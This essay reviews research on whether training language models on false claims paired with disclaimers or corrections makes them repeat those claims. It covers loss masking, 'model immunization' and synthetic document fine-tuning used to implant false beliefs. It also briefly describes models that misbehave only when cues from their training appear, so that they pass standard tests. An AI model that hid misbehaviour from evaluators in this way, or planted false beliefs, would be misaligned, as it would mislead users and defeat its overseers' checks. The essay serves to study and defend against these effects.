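# Can Training a Language Model on Labeled Falsehoods Make It Repeat Them?

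## What a model learns from a sentence marked false

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples to change how it behaves, for example to make it answer questions politely or handle a company's paperwork. Both stages adjust the same large collection of numbers, called the model's parameters.

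Some fine-tuning examples contain false claims on purpose. A model that answers the public's questions will encounter popular myths, so some researchers have proposed training it on those myths beforehand, each with a note that it is wrong, as a kind of vaccination. A false claim with such a note is a *labeled falsehood*. The note is a *disclaimer* if it only rejects the claim, and a *correction* if it also gives the true answer. The worry is that the model will learn the claim but not the note. It would then state the myth more often than it would have without this training, perhaps only when someone rewords the question or applies slight pressure.

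### One example, word by word

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on this text:

> Lake Baikal is in Mongolia. That is false: Lake Baikal is in Russia.

A person who reads it learns that the lake is in Russia. Ordinary training gets something else out of it. The software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words; "words" will do here) and turns it into a string of small prediction exercises. Given "Lake Baikal is in", predict "Mongolia". Given "Lake Baikal is in Mongolia. That is", predict "false". Given everything up to the last word, predict "Russia". This is next-token prediction. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used piece of fine-tuning software, gives the standard objective, which is to make the following sum as small as possible:

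L = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the word at position t, and p is the probability that the model gives that word after reading the words before it. The sum is the *loss*. If the model gives "Mongolia" a probability of 0.01, that word adds about 4.6 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9 it would add about 0.1. The formula is the same whether or not a sentence is true, so training to reduce the loss nudges the parameters toward making "Mongolia" more likely after "Lake Baikal is in", just as it makes "false" and "Russia" more likely after the words that precede them.

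Developers can leave chosen words out of the sum, which is called *loss masking*. The model still uses the masked words to predict later ones, but it isn't trained to produce them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual practice, which is to apply the loss to every word in pretraining but mask the user's side when fine-tuning on conversations, so that the model learns to write responses and not user queries. In longer conversations, some developers train on all of the assistant's replies and others only on the last. If the assistant makes a mistake in its first reply and takes it back in its second, training on all the replies trains the model to produce the mistake, while training only on the last reply masks it.

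A false claim in the user's turn may or may not be a training target, so one has to check the training setup. Hugging Face's software masks the prompt by default when the data come as pairs of prompt and completion, but a developer who supplies a plain list of chat messages has to switch the masking on. Full masking also may not be the best method. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that, in tests on five models, giving the prompt's words a low-to-moderate weight worked better than giving them none.

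### Before the claim, after it, or in the user's turn

A language model processes text from left to right, so when it reaches the false word, it has processed the label only if the label comes before that word.

| Arrangement | What the model has read when it reaches "Mongolia" | Does training push it to write "Mongolia"? | What else does training push it to write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label first: "The next sentence is false. Lake Baikal is in Mongolia." | The label, then "Lake Baikal is in" | Yes, after the label | The label, unless the developer masks it |
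| Label last: "Lake Baikal is in Mongolia. That sentence is false." | Only "Lake Baikal is in" | Yes, with no label in view | The label, after the claim |
| Masked user's turn: the user asks whether Lake Baikal is in Mongolia, and the assistant replies, "No, it is in Russia." | The user's question so far | No | The reply, after the claim |

When the label comes after the claim, the model learns to predict "Mongolia" from the same preceding words as in a document that simply asserts the claim. The label can still help, since learning to predict "That sentence is false" updates the same parameters and favors whatever internal features help the model tell that the claim is wrong. But this adds to the training on "Mongolia" rather than canceling it.

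The closest experimental parallel is a pretraining study, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), which trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web pages with a description, such as the page's address or a quality score, placed before or after the text. The models were trained to predict the description only when it came after the text, so they had to infer it from the page. One description, a rough quality grade with only three values, is about as close as the study gets to a true/false label. Placed before the text, the grade did not improve the average score over nine benchmarks (46.6, against 46.7 with no description). Placed after the text, it raised the average to 47.1. The difference is small, and the benchmarks measure general knowledge rather than resistance to a myth, but the result fits the idea that a label at the end teaches recognition. A model could plausibly get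 better at judging "Lake Baikal is in Mongolia" when shown the sentence, while also becoming more likely to write it.

When a label comes first, the model learns to write "Mongolia" after reading that a falsehood is coming. Ideally, this training would affect the model only when the label is present. There is some evidence that what a model learns does depend on labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models that always saw a page's web address before its text, with the loss computed only on the text. They did worse when the address was missing, and the remedy was to use pages without addresses for the last 10% of training. Such dependence is a drawback for useful knowledge but desirable for a false claim. However, the models only did worse without the address, which is far from forgetting everything they had learned.

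Putting the false claim in a masked user's turn looks safest, because training never pushes the model to write it. Studies of data theft suggest how much protection masking gives. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that an attacker could no longer extract users' questions from a model once developers had masked them, but *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that masking reduced the leak without stopping it.

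An experiment by Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, shows more clearly what a model still learns when part of its training text is masked. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B, a small open model, on facts about invented authors, masking the authors' names wherever they occurred, and then asked it questions about the authors. The model wrote an author's name in 34.3% of its answers after ordinary training and in 4.1% after masked training. The untouched model scored 57.5% because it copied names out of the questions, so the measure picks up copying as well as memory. Yet the model with masked training had learned the facts, answering 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training and 3.5% without fine-tuning. For example, it could report that a certain novelist wrote chick lit, although it had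 never had to produce the novelist's name in training.

So masked words still affect what a model learns. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) write in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that masked input "affects its target predictions and parameter updates". With a correction, the hope is that the model learns to link the question to "No, it is in Russia". Masking makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

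Many corrections repeat the myth, as in "No, Lake Baikal is not in Mongolia; it is in Russia." This makes "Mongolia" a training target again, because it appears in the assistant's reply. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a similar case by planting four-digit codes in fine-tuning examples for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The code always appeared in the reply that the model had to write, and the experimenters varied whether it also appeared in the masked input. When it did, the model learned to copy it. After 64 repetitions, median recall without the code in the input was still below 1.2 on a scale with a maximum of 13.29. When the experimenters put a different code in the input, the model reproduced the new one every time. When the training input did not show the code, so the model could not copy it, median recall reached the maximum after 16 repetitions.

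The result for four random digits may not carry over to a claim about geography, which can be connected to much that a model has already learned. If it does, a correction that repeats a myth from the user's question should leave a weaker trace than a document that brings up the myth unprompted. Repeating the myth in a reply would then be less of a problem than introducing it there.

### Stating, mentioning and preferring

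Testing whether the training has backfired requires counting how often the model asserts the false claims. An *assertion* is an output in which the model states the claim as true, such as "Lake Baikal is in Mongolia." The output "Some people place Lake Baikal in Mongolia, but it is in Russia" only mentions the claim. Philosophers call this the distinction between use and mention, and automatic graders confuse the two. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) gives the example of a sentence that calls a claim about vaccines inaccurate, and shows how software can classify such a sentence as misinformation. This error is especially likely with labeled falsehoods, because a model that has learned its corrections well will often mention the myths when it rejects them. A grader that searched for the word "Mongolia" would mark the correct answer about Lake Baikal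 as false.

Which answer a model prefers is a separate question from which answer it gives. To measure preference, a tester offers two answers and checks which gets the higher probability. Suppose the model gives "Mongolia" a probability of 0.02 and "Russia" 0.01, and otherwise replies that it isn't sure. It prefers the false answer but almost never asserts it. If it instead gives "Russia" 0.6 and "Mongolia" 0.3, it prefers the truth, but three users in ten will get the myth if the software draws answers at random according to their probabilities. Schwarzschild and colleagues make the same distinction in their tests, where a code could rank first among all 10,000 candidates without the model producing it. A shift in preference is a useful early sign, but it does not show that the model will repeat the claim to users.

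### More likely than what?

Suppose 6% of the model's answers after fine-tuning place Lake Baikal in Mongolia. That figure alone doesn't show that the labeled falsehoods caused the error. The model may have already made this mistake because of errors in the web pages it was first trained on. Fine-tuning of any kind may also have made it less accurate about geography or more likely to guess.

Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself addresses only the first possibility. A better comparison is with an *unexposed control*, a model given the same amount and kind of training without the false claim. The *exposure effect* is the model's assertion rate after training on the labeled falsehood minus the control's assertion rate. If the trained model outputs "Mongolia" 6% of the time, the effect is zero if the control's rate is also 6%, and five percentage points if the control's rate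 is 1%.

The idea has a precedent in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), which defines a model's memorization of a text as its expected performance on that text when the training data include it, minus its expected performance when they don't. To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each on a random quarter of the documents, and for every document compared the models trained on it with those that weren't. *TRAP* (2026) explains that keeping everything else alike cancels out whatever a model would have learned from the rest of the data, leaving the effect of the text itself. For Lake Baikal, the control model should be trained on just as many short geography texts, including some that reject other false claims. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the myth with that of learning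 to write "that is false".

The order and mix of examples also need to match. In one experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues, moving a code's eight appearances from the start of training to the end raised the median recall score from 3.26 to 6.80.

Testing whether labeled falsehoods are harmless requires a control model that never saw the claim. Suppose a model repeats a false claim 60% of the time after unlabeled training, 15% after labeled training and 3% with no exposure. The label prevents three quarters of the repetitions, but the model still repeats the claim five times as often as it would have if the developer had left it out. Comparing only labeled with unlabeled training would show that the label helps but would miss this remaining effect.

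Another experiment by Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. They continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B on ordinary text mixed with some toxic Reddit posts, and masked the loss on the toxic passages. They compared the result with a model trained on the toxic passages in full and with the original model, which had not been trained on any of the Reddit posts. They also trained a model on only the harmless Reddit sentences, to separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of training on Reddit text. The original model wrote the least toxic text. As the experimenters added more toxic posts, masking led to "much smaller increases" in toxic output than full training did. Toxic output still rose with masking, so the result doesn't show that masked exposure is harmless.

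### When a question looks like the training text

Why might a model that has learned the correction state the claim anyway? One way to think about it is to suppose that the model has picked up two habits. In settings that resemble its labeled falsehoods, it writes the false claim; elsewhere it answers normally. Let F be the event that the model treats a question as a setting for labeled falsehoods. Then

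P(claim | question) = P(F) · P(claim | F) + (1 − P(F)) · P(claim | not F)

where every probability on the right is the one that holds for that particular question, and "claim" means an assertion of it. Take some invented numbers. Under F the model asserts the claim with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.01. If P(F) is 0.01, the total is 0.009 + 0.0099, or about 2%. If P(F) is 0.30, the total is 0.27 + 0.007, or about 28%. Nothing about the two habits has changed between these cases. The model has only become readier to take the question for the kind of text in which the falsehood belongs.

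This is an illustration, and nobody has found such a mechanism inside a model. The formula holds for any event F, so it explains something only if models really behave as though they had two such modes. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) similarly write a model's output as a weighted mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part, and show how a prompt can shift the weights.

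Still, the arithmetic shows that exposure can make the same model more accurate on one question and less accurate on another. Suppose the unexposed control gets the lake wrong 5% of the time, however the question is worded. On a plain question, with P(F) at 0.01, the trained model gets it wrong 2% of the time, so the labeled falsehood has helped. On a question that raises P(F) to 0.30, the trained model is wrong 28% of the time, 23 points worse than the control. The break-even point is a P(F) of about 4.5%. More training on the plain question would barely help with the second one. Even if it reduced the 0.01 to zero, the model would still repeat the myth on the second question 27% of the time.

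The position of the label matters here too. Under F, a model trained on text with the label last may write the claim and then reject it, which makes the whole output a mention. If it stops after the first sentence, the output is an assertion. A model trained with the label first learned the claim as something that follows a warning, and a user who sees only the continuation doesn't see that warning.

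Whether P(F) stays low on ordinary questions needs testing, because experiments with bad behavior instead of false claims give reason to doubt it. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a marker and trained a model of 120 billion parameters on documents in which AI systems misbehave only where the marker is present. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice under the marker and tested it without the marker. On tests unlike the fine-tuning data, it misbehaved 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but hadn't been trained on the documents. The documents therefore partly confined the misbehavior to the marker, but prompts that resembled the fine-tuning data brought more of it back, even without the marker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports models that scored 0% for misbehavior on standard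 tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from their training. If false claims work the same way, a developer who asks only the plain question will miss the 28% rate because the test will show only the 2%.

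## False claims paired with corrections as a vaccine for models

The vaccination idea comes from research on persuasion. Inoculation theory, which the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested in the early 1960s, holds that people resist a misleading argument better if they have already met a weakened version of it. CREST's *Can we inoculate against fake news*, an article from a British center for security research, explains that a vaccine imitates an infection so that the body makes antibodies, and an inoculating message similarly gets people to think of counter-arguments, which protect them against later misinformation.

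In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2026) propose *model immunization*, which fine-tunes a model on false claims paired with their corrections, mixed in with truthful text. They argue that models pick up misinformation partly as a style of writing. Misinformation often contains phrases like "some experts believe", citations to studies that don't exist, or questions with an unsupported premise, such as "When did the government admit the cover-up?" A model that learned to recognize these patterns could reject false claims it had never seen, which it would need to do because new falsehoods appear faster than anyone can collect them.

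The proposal has four requirements. The *dosage* should be 5 to 10% of the tokens in the fine-tuning data, with truthful material making up the rest. *Labeling* means pairing every false claim with an explicit correction. *Quarantine* means that developers store the false claims apart from the other training data, and fact-checkers verify them before anyone mixes them in. *Diversity* means drawing the claims from many subjects and styles, so that the model learns what they have in common.

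The vaccine analogy is loose in one important way, because a vaccine contains a weakened pathogen, while these training pairs state the false claim in full next to a correction. Quarantine doesn't weaken the claim, since quarantine ends when training begins. The claim is weakened only if the model learns to connect it to the correction.

### What the experiments found

Raza and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-3-mini, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used 1,611 fact-checked false claims with corrections and 30,609 question-answer pairs from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. Their tests included TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. They also gave the models 200 false claims that were not in the training data and counted how often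 the models rejected them.

Both scores rose for every model. The average on TruthfulQA went from 40.1 to 52.5, and the average rejection rate from 45.8% to 76.0%. Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, gained the least, but its rejection rate still rose by 26.5 points, which is too large a change to be chance with 200 test claims per model.

In a second experiment, a model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. Raza and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned patterns as well as particular myths. But the results table doesn't give the untuned model's scores by topic, so it's hard to tell how much of the 61.8% came from the training. If the untuned model's score on politics was near the first experiment's 45.8% average, the gain was about 16 points.

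The third experiment varied the dosage for Mistral-7B-Instruct. It also recorded the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, to check whether the model was losing general knowledge.

| Share of labeled falsehoods | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (untuned model) | 42.3 | 47.5% | 58.4 |
| 2% | 47.8 | 64.5% | 58.2 |
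| 5% | 55.8 | 79.0% | 57.9 |
| 10% | 57.2 | 83.5% | 57.1 |
| 20% | 56.8 | 85.0% | 55.2 |

A 5% dose is enough to get most of the benefit. Going from 10% to 20% raises rejection by 1.5 points, or three claims out of 200, while TruthfulQA falls slightly and MMLU also falls. The 1.9-point MMLU loss given in the accompanying text is relative to the 10% dose. Relative to the untuned model, the loss is 3.2 points.

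The numbers of claims are also inconsistent. The appendix gives 1,847 claims instead of 1,611, and adding the 200 test claims to 1,611 gives only 1,811. Since 1,611 is exactly 5% of the 32,220 training examples, the dose seems to have been a share of examples, although the proposal defines it as a share of tokens. Repeating the experiment requires knowing which was used, because a one-line claim is much shorter than a question about a long passage. If the dose is a share of examples, reaching 20% with only 1,611 claims means either using each claim nearly five times or cutting the SQuAD pairs to about 6,400. The last row of the table may therefore reflect repetition or a shortage of truthful data as well as the dose.

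### The missing controls

Every headline gain is a fine-tuned model's improvement over an untuned one. The 0% row in the dosage table is also the untuned model, with the same scores as in the first experiment. None of the three experiments includes a model fine-tuned on the SQuAD pairs alone, so the results can't separate the effect of the labeled falsehoods from that of 30,000 other examples.

Practice on short, direct answers might make a model hedge less and so reject more false claims, while practice on reading comprehension might make it readier to accept whatever a prompt contains. The dosage table partly gets around this problem, because every row below the first had some truthful data mixed in. Between the 2% and 5% doses, rejection rose by 14.5 points and TruthfulQA by 8, which is decent evidence that the claim-correction pairs have an effect. But this comparison doesn't show what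 caused the jump from 0% to 2%, which accounts for 17 of the 31.5 points of rejection gained at the recommended dose.

No one appears to have published a replication. The closest follow-up, *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), cites the proposal and includes the control it lacks. Kanaan and colleagues studied AI assistants that can take simulated actions, such as submitting a form or sending a payment. In one training example, a notice tells students that their university is closing and that they must reapply for financial aid by 5 p.m. The user asks the assistant to submit the application, and the model learns to take no action and reply with a fixed sentence saying that the message may be false or a scam. The training set had 249 such false notices, each paired with a genuine one on which the model learned to act. The control models trained on the same number of examples,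 all genuine. The researchers trained each version three times and tested it on 204 real scams and false claims, adapted to the same set of tools. In half the tests, they first asked the model to rate how credible the message was.

| Model and test | Harmful actions, untrained | Harmful actions, genuine examples only | Harmful actions, false and genuine examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
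| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% |

Training on genuine examples alone made both models more likely to do harm. Comparing the first Llama row with the untrained model gives the false notices a benefit of 50 points, but the proper comparison gives 70, so the usual before-and-after comparison understated the benefit in this case. Harmless-looking fine-tuning data can therefore move the result by 20 points, though this doesn't show which way the bias runs for SQuAD.

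The protection also depended heavily on whether the test included the credibility question. Without it, the benefit shrank to 27 points for Llama and 55 for Gemma, and Llama's varied so much between training runs that the true benefit could be zero. The training examples contained no credibility question, so adding one to the test apparently helped the models use what they had already learned, which is worrying if real users don't ask it.

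Even this control was not trained to decline requests, so the comparison combines the effect of seeing false notices with the effect of learning to refuse. Raza and colleagues similarly have no model trained on the true answers without the false claims. Training on "Lake Baikal is in Russia" alone might help as much as training on the myth and its correction, in which case developers could get the benefit without exposing the model to the myth.

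*Beyond Belief* also provides indirect evidence on whether the false examples are needed. In a separate part of the paper, Kanaan and colleagues put warnings in the prompt and did no training. They compared a plain warning about misinformation with longer messages, modeled on psychological inoculation, that added an example and a refutation. In the main experiment, which used 196 false notices, the longer messages worked no better than the plain warning for any of five models. Llama-3.1-8B carried out 53% of the harmful requests after the plain warning and 62 or 63% after the longer messages. An earlier, smaller experiment had found a clear advantage for a worked example with Gemma-2-27B, but the advantage disappeared with a second model and reversed with a third. Prompts and training sets work differently, so these results don't refute the vaccine approach. But the example is what distinguishes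 a vaccine from a warning, and in these experiments adding one usually didn't help.

### Would an immunized model also reject true claims?

A model that rejected every claim would score 100% on the 200 false ones. Ruling out a shift in that direction requires testing the model on true claims too, and Raza and colleagues report no such test. If immunization raised the rejection of true claims by the same 30 points as the rejection of false ones, the model would be right exactly as often as before on an even mix of the two. MMLU wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model has to choose the best of four answers and can't reject them all. Raza and colleagues do warn that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all.

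Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite a reanalysis of inoculation games which found that human players became more skeptical without getting better at telling true from false. Their own experiments with language models bear on the claim that falsehoods can be recognized by their style. They briefed models on persuasion tactics common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and authority, and asked them to rate how believable various claims were from 1 to 7. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the briefing lowered the average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but didn't lower the rating of false ones, so the gap between them halved from 0.88 to 0.44. When Guo and colleagues added a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false, the gap grew to 1.96.

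GPT-4o-mini improved even without the reminder, so the harm isn't inevitable. But public health agencies also cite authorities and appeal to fear. If an immunized model has learned to associate such language with falsehood, it will reject some true statements, and the same habit will raise its score on a test made up entirely of false claims.

Kanaan and colleagues measured how often their trained models completed genuine requests. When the credibility question came first, Llama completed 96.6%, compared with 99.5% for its control, while Gemma's rate fell from 99.3% to 83.9%. Without the question, both models completed about 99%. Gemma showed a larger reduction in harm with the question than without it, but it also lost real usefulness with the question and almost none without it.

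### What happens to the claims in the vaccine?

The 200 test claims were new to the models, which is the right choice for testing whether resistance spreads to unfamiliar falsehoods. But none of the three experiments measures how often an immunized model asserts the false claims it trained on, and interpreting that figure would require a control model that never saw them. The strong results on new claims therefore don't show whether exposure made the models more likely to repeat the old ones, less likely, or neither. *Beyond Belief* has the same gap, since the scams and false claims in its tests were also new.

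The first version of the paper, from 2025, came a little closer with a small trial of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 500 false statements with brief refutations, alongside truthful questions and answers. The test had 100 prompts that contained a false premise or invited a misconception, and 100 ordinary trivia questions. "Many" of the misinformation prompts differed from the training claims, which implies that some did not, but they were scored together, so we can't tell how the model did on the familiar ones. In one sample exchange based on a training claim, the models were asked whether COVID-19 vaccines implant microchips. The original model answered that some people worry about that but evidence is limited, while the fine-tuned model answered "No" and called it a debunked conspiracy theory.

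That is clearly a better answer to a very simple question. It also shows that the rejection rate can rise without the assertion rate falling. The original model hedged, so it neither rejected the myth nor asserted it. If many of the untuned models' failures were hedges like this one, immunization could have raised the rejection rate by 30 points while reducing false assertions by much less.

Getting a model to reject a false claim instead of hedging is still useful, and published fact-checks may already do this outside experiments. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* audits how four leading models respond to 63 fabrications from influence operations, and reports that a single published fact-check can be enough to shift a model from hedging to rejecting. Most fact-checks repeat the claim they refute, so this is encouraging for the vaccine idea. However, the audit didn't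 test fine-tuning, and the fabrications that attract fact-checkers may differ in other ways from those that don't.

A model can also reject a claim when asked about it and still rely on it. Kanaan and colleagues had five models rate the false notices before acting on them. When a model rated a notice's credibility at 3 or less out of 7, it still carried out the harmful request at rates ranging from 27% for Gemini-3.6-Flash to 99% for Qwen3-14B.

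### The penalty that isn't in the formula

Raza and colleagues describe immunization as supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. The standard formula for this contains no penalty for repeating the false claims used in training, yet the first version of their paper lists such a penalty among its safeguards. That penalty would directly lower the probability of each myth.

If the developer masks the false claim, the loss covers only the words of the correction. Training then makes the correction more likely to follow the claim, but doesn't penalize the model for becoming more likely to write the claim itself. Without masking, training rewards the model for writing the claim. The first version of the paper mentions a "custom objective", but describes training the model to produce the refutation when given the false claim, which ordinary fine-tuning already does.

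A real penalty would need a term of its own, such as

−log(1 − p(claim | prompt))

This adds about 2.3 to the loss if the model gives the claim a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01. Researchers call training with such terms *unlikelihood training*. Some of the preference-based methods that Raza and colleagues contrast with their own also work more like a penalty, because they train on pairs of answers and make the rejected answer less likely relative to the preferred one.

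Ordinary fine-tuning suppresses false answers indirectly. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so if training raises "No" to 0.95 after the question "Is Lake Baikal in Mongolia?", at most 0.05 remains for "Yes". This probably explains much of why immunized models do well when someone shows them a false claim. But the suppression acts directly only on the answer to that question. If a user instead asks for a paragraph about Mongolia's lakes, whether "Baikal" has become more or less likely to appear depends on how the training generalizes. The correction may itself have trained the model to write the myth's words, as in "COVID-19 vaccines do not contain microchips".

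Another proposed way to immunize a model is to train it to write the false claims itself. The psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko suggested this in a 2026 commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* quotes at length. Developers would add an instruction to produce misinformation, fine-tune the model on false health claims under that instruction, and then remove the instruction. Van der Linden and Kyrychenko expect that the model, once told to be helpful instead, would be more truthful and push back on false claims. Raza and colleagues, by contrast, want the model to learn to refute a claim wherever it comes up. Van der Linden and Kyrychenko's method relies on the model asserting the claims only when given the instruction to misinform. Even occasional failures would matter, because the model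 would have practiced asserting every one of the claims.

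## False documents that carry a disclaimer

Van der Linden and Kyrychenko's proposal relies on an instruction to contain a false claim, much as a labeled falsehood relies on its disclaimer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Believe It or Not*. They studied how thoroughly a developer can change what a model treats as true, and most of their experiments used false claims without labels. In an appendix, though, they added warnings to the training documents, and the model still picked up the claims unless they were absurd.

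Their method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Developers also use it outside such experiments. Anthropic, for example, uses it as one step in aligning its Claude models, training them on documents that fit the principles the company has written for them.

### Forty thousand documents about one false fact

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights. In one of the false facts that Slocum and colleagues used, the amendment passed by 52% to 48%.

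They started with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, including its causes and consequences. In the Kansas story, the amendment passed because of high rural turnout, and a six-week abortion ban took effect immediately. A language model then listed kinds of documents that could mention these events, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. It came up with specific documents of each kind, wrote them, and then criticized and revised its drafts. This produced 40,000 documents about the Kansas vote, each about 500 tokens long, for a total of about 20 million tokens.

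The researchers mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on the mixture. They used the pretraining objective, so the loss covered all the text in each document except a short masked tag at the top of each synthetic one. In most experiments, each model learned only one false fact.

The main experiments used 24 facts in four classes. (A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its original training data end.)

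| Class | Number of facts | What the model already knows | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Nothing that contradicts the claim | Assad's government crushed the Syrian uprising of December 2024 |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The real event, though the false one is conceivable | Kansas passed the amendment |
| Subtle | 5 | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on inspection | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
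| Egregious | 9 | Basic facts that rule the claim out | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call "belief", mainly through the model's answers. Three of their tests are most relevant here. In the first, the model answers an open question about the topic, and a second language model judges whether the answer fits the false story or the true one. The second test is a multiple-choice question with one true and one false option. In the third and hardest, the model reads full descriptions of both stories and answers which is more likely to be true.

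Of the three tests, the open question comes closest to measuring how often the model asserts the claim, because an answer that mentions the claim only to reject it counts as fitting the true story. But the score leaves out ambiguous answers, so a model that hedged nine times and asserted the claim once would score 100%. The other two tests measure preference rather than assertion.

Training on unlabeled false documents usually worked. Models answered open questions in line with the false story and, except for the egregious facts, mostly kept to it on harder tests. Slocum and colleagues compared these models with the original Llama, not with a control trained on 40,000 documents about something else. The missing control hardly matters for a claim like the Kansas result, since unrelated documents wouldn't teach a model that the amendment passed. It matters more for events after the training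 cutoff, where the original model already favored many of the false versions, but the disclaimer experiments didn't include such events.

### Warnings at the top

In the simplest disclaimer experiment, each synthetic document opened with a sentence explaining that someone had inserted the document into the training data of language models "to make them believe something false". A longer disclaimer also summarized the false story and identified which parts were false. A more conspicuous one included the phrase "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

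The researchers also tried warnings in conversations. They generated chats in which a user asks for help and the assistant works the false claim into its answer, for example by recommending an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes instead of 350°F. They trained on both sides of the conversation and put the warning at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply.

| Training text | Belief in egregious facts | Belief in subtle facts and false events before the cutoff |
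|---|---|---|
| Documents with the one-sentence warning | Lower | Little or no change |
| Documents from "Makebelievistan" | Lower | Little or no change |
| Documents with the false parts pointed out | Lower | Little or no change |
| Chats with a warning in the user's message | Lower | No change |
| Chats with a warning in the assistant's reply | Lower, but by slightly less | No change |

Slocum and colleagues present these results in bar charts and describe them in the text, but don't give the values or the number of facts each bar covers. Several neighboring experiments used the same six facts, two from each class. If the disclaimer experiments did too, the finding that warnings help with egregious facts rests on only the cake recipe and a supposed custom among programmers of writing "ignore below" in their code, which is weak evidence for a general rule about absurd claims. The null result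 for plausible claims is better supported, because it held for two classes and several wordings, in documents and in chats.

Most of these disclaimers don't give the true answer. The longer one is nearly a correction in the Kansas case, since an amendment that didn't pass must have failed. For Roman concrete, it rules out methane without giving the real mechanism. To get the mechanism right, a model trained on that disclaimer would have to rely on its earlier knowledge of concrete, which the 40,000 documents train it to replace.

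When Slocum and colleagues asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer and recognized the documents as false. The researchers suggest that a model either doesn't use this ability during training or recognizes the text as false and absorbs the claim anyway, but their experiments don't show which. Recognizing the text as false need not stop the model from absorbing the claim, since the training objective rewards it for predicting the text either way.

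### Why plausible claims got through

Another of their results makes the failure less surprising. Synthetic document fine-tuning tends to make a model bring up its false fact where it doesn't belong. One false fact was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and a unanimous vote from a panel of government advisers. When asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, one model brought up the policy questions raised by treatments like Relyvrio. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone did this much more often than the original Llama. The measure counts any mention of the topic, accurate or not, so it doesn't show that the models made more false claims.

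The 40,000 web pages and the masked tag were meant to reduce unprompted mentions, and they did, although the final models still mentioned their topics somewhat more often than the original model. The models' belief in the false facts stayed about as strong. So a fixed string at the top of the training documents changed when a model raised a topic but barely changed what it said when asked about it. A disclaimer is also a string at the top of a document, so it may well have the same effect. This is a guess, because Slocum and colleagues don't report unprompted mentions for the documents with warnings.

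Besides disclaimers, the researchers tested less direct signals of trustworthiness. They had a language model rewrite the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The choice of source made no difference to belief, although earlier work suggests that models can learn to trust reliable-looking sources. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief somewhat, mostly on the side-by-side test. But the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the wording may not have been the cause.

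Realism hardly mattered either. The original Llama rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, often nearly as obviously as those with a warning at the top, but still learned from them. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique didn't protect the model from it. Belief was stronger when the documents were consistent with the false story and stated it directly. Adding a warning at the top doesn't change either of these features in the text below it.

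A claim's plausibility made a large difference to whether Llama believed it after training. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability Llama gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions about each of the 24 facts. The correlation between that probability and belief after training was between 0.57 and 0.64 on four of five tests and 0.39 on the other. The caption labels these values r², but the charts label them r. If the charts are right, the original probability accounts for a third to two fifths of the variation on those four tests. Llama's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted belief less well.

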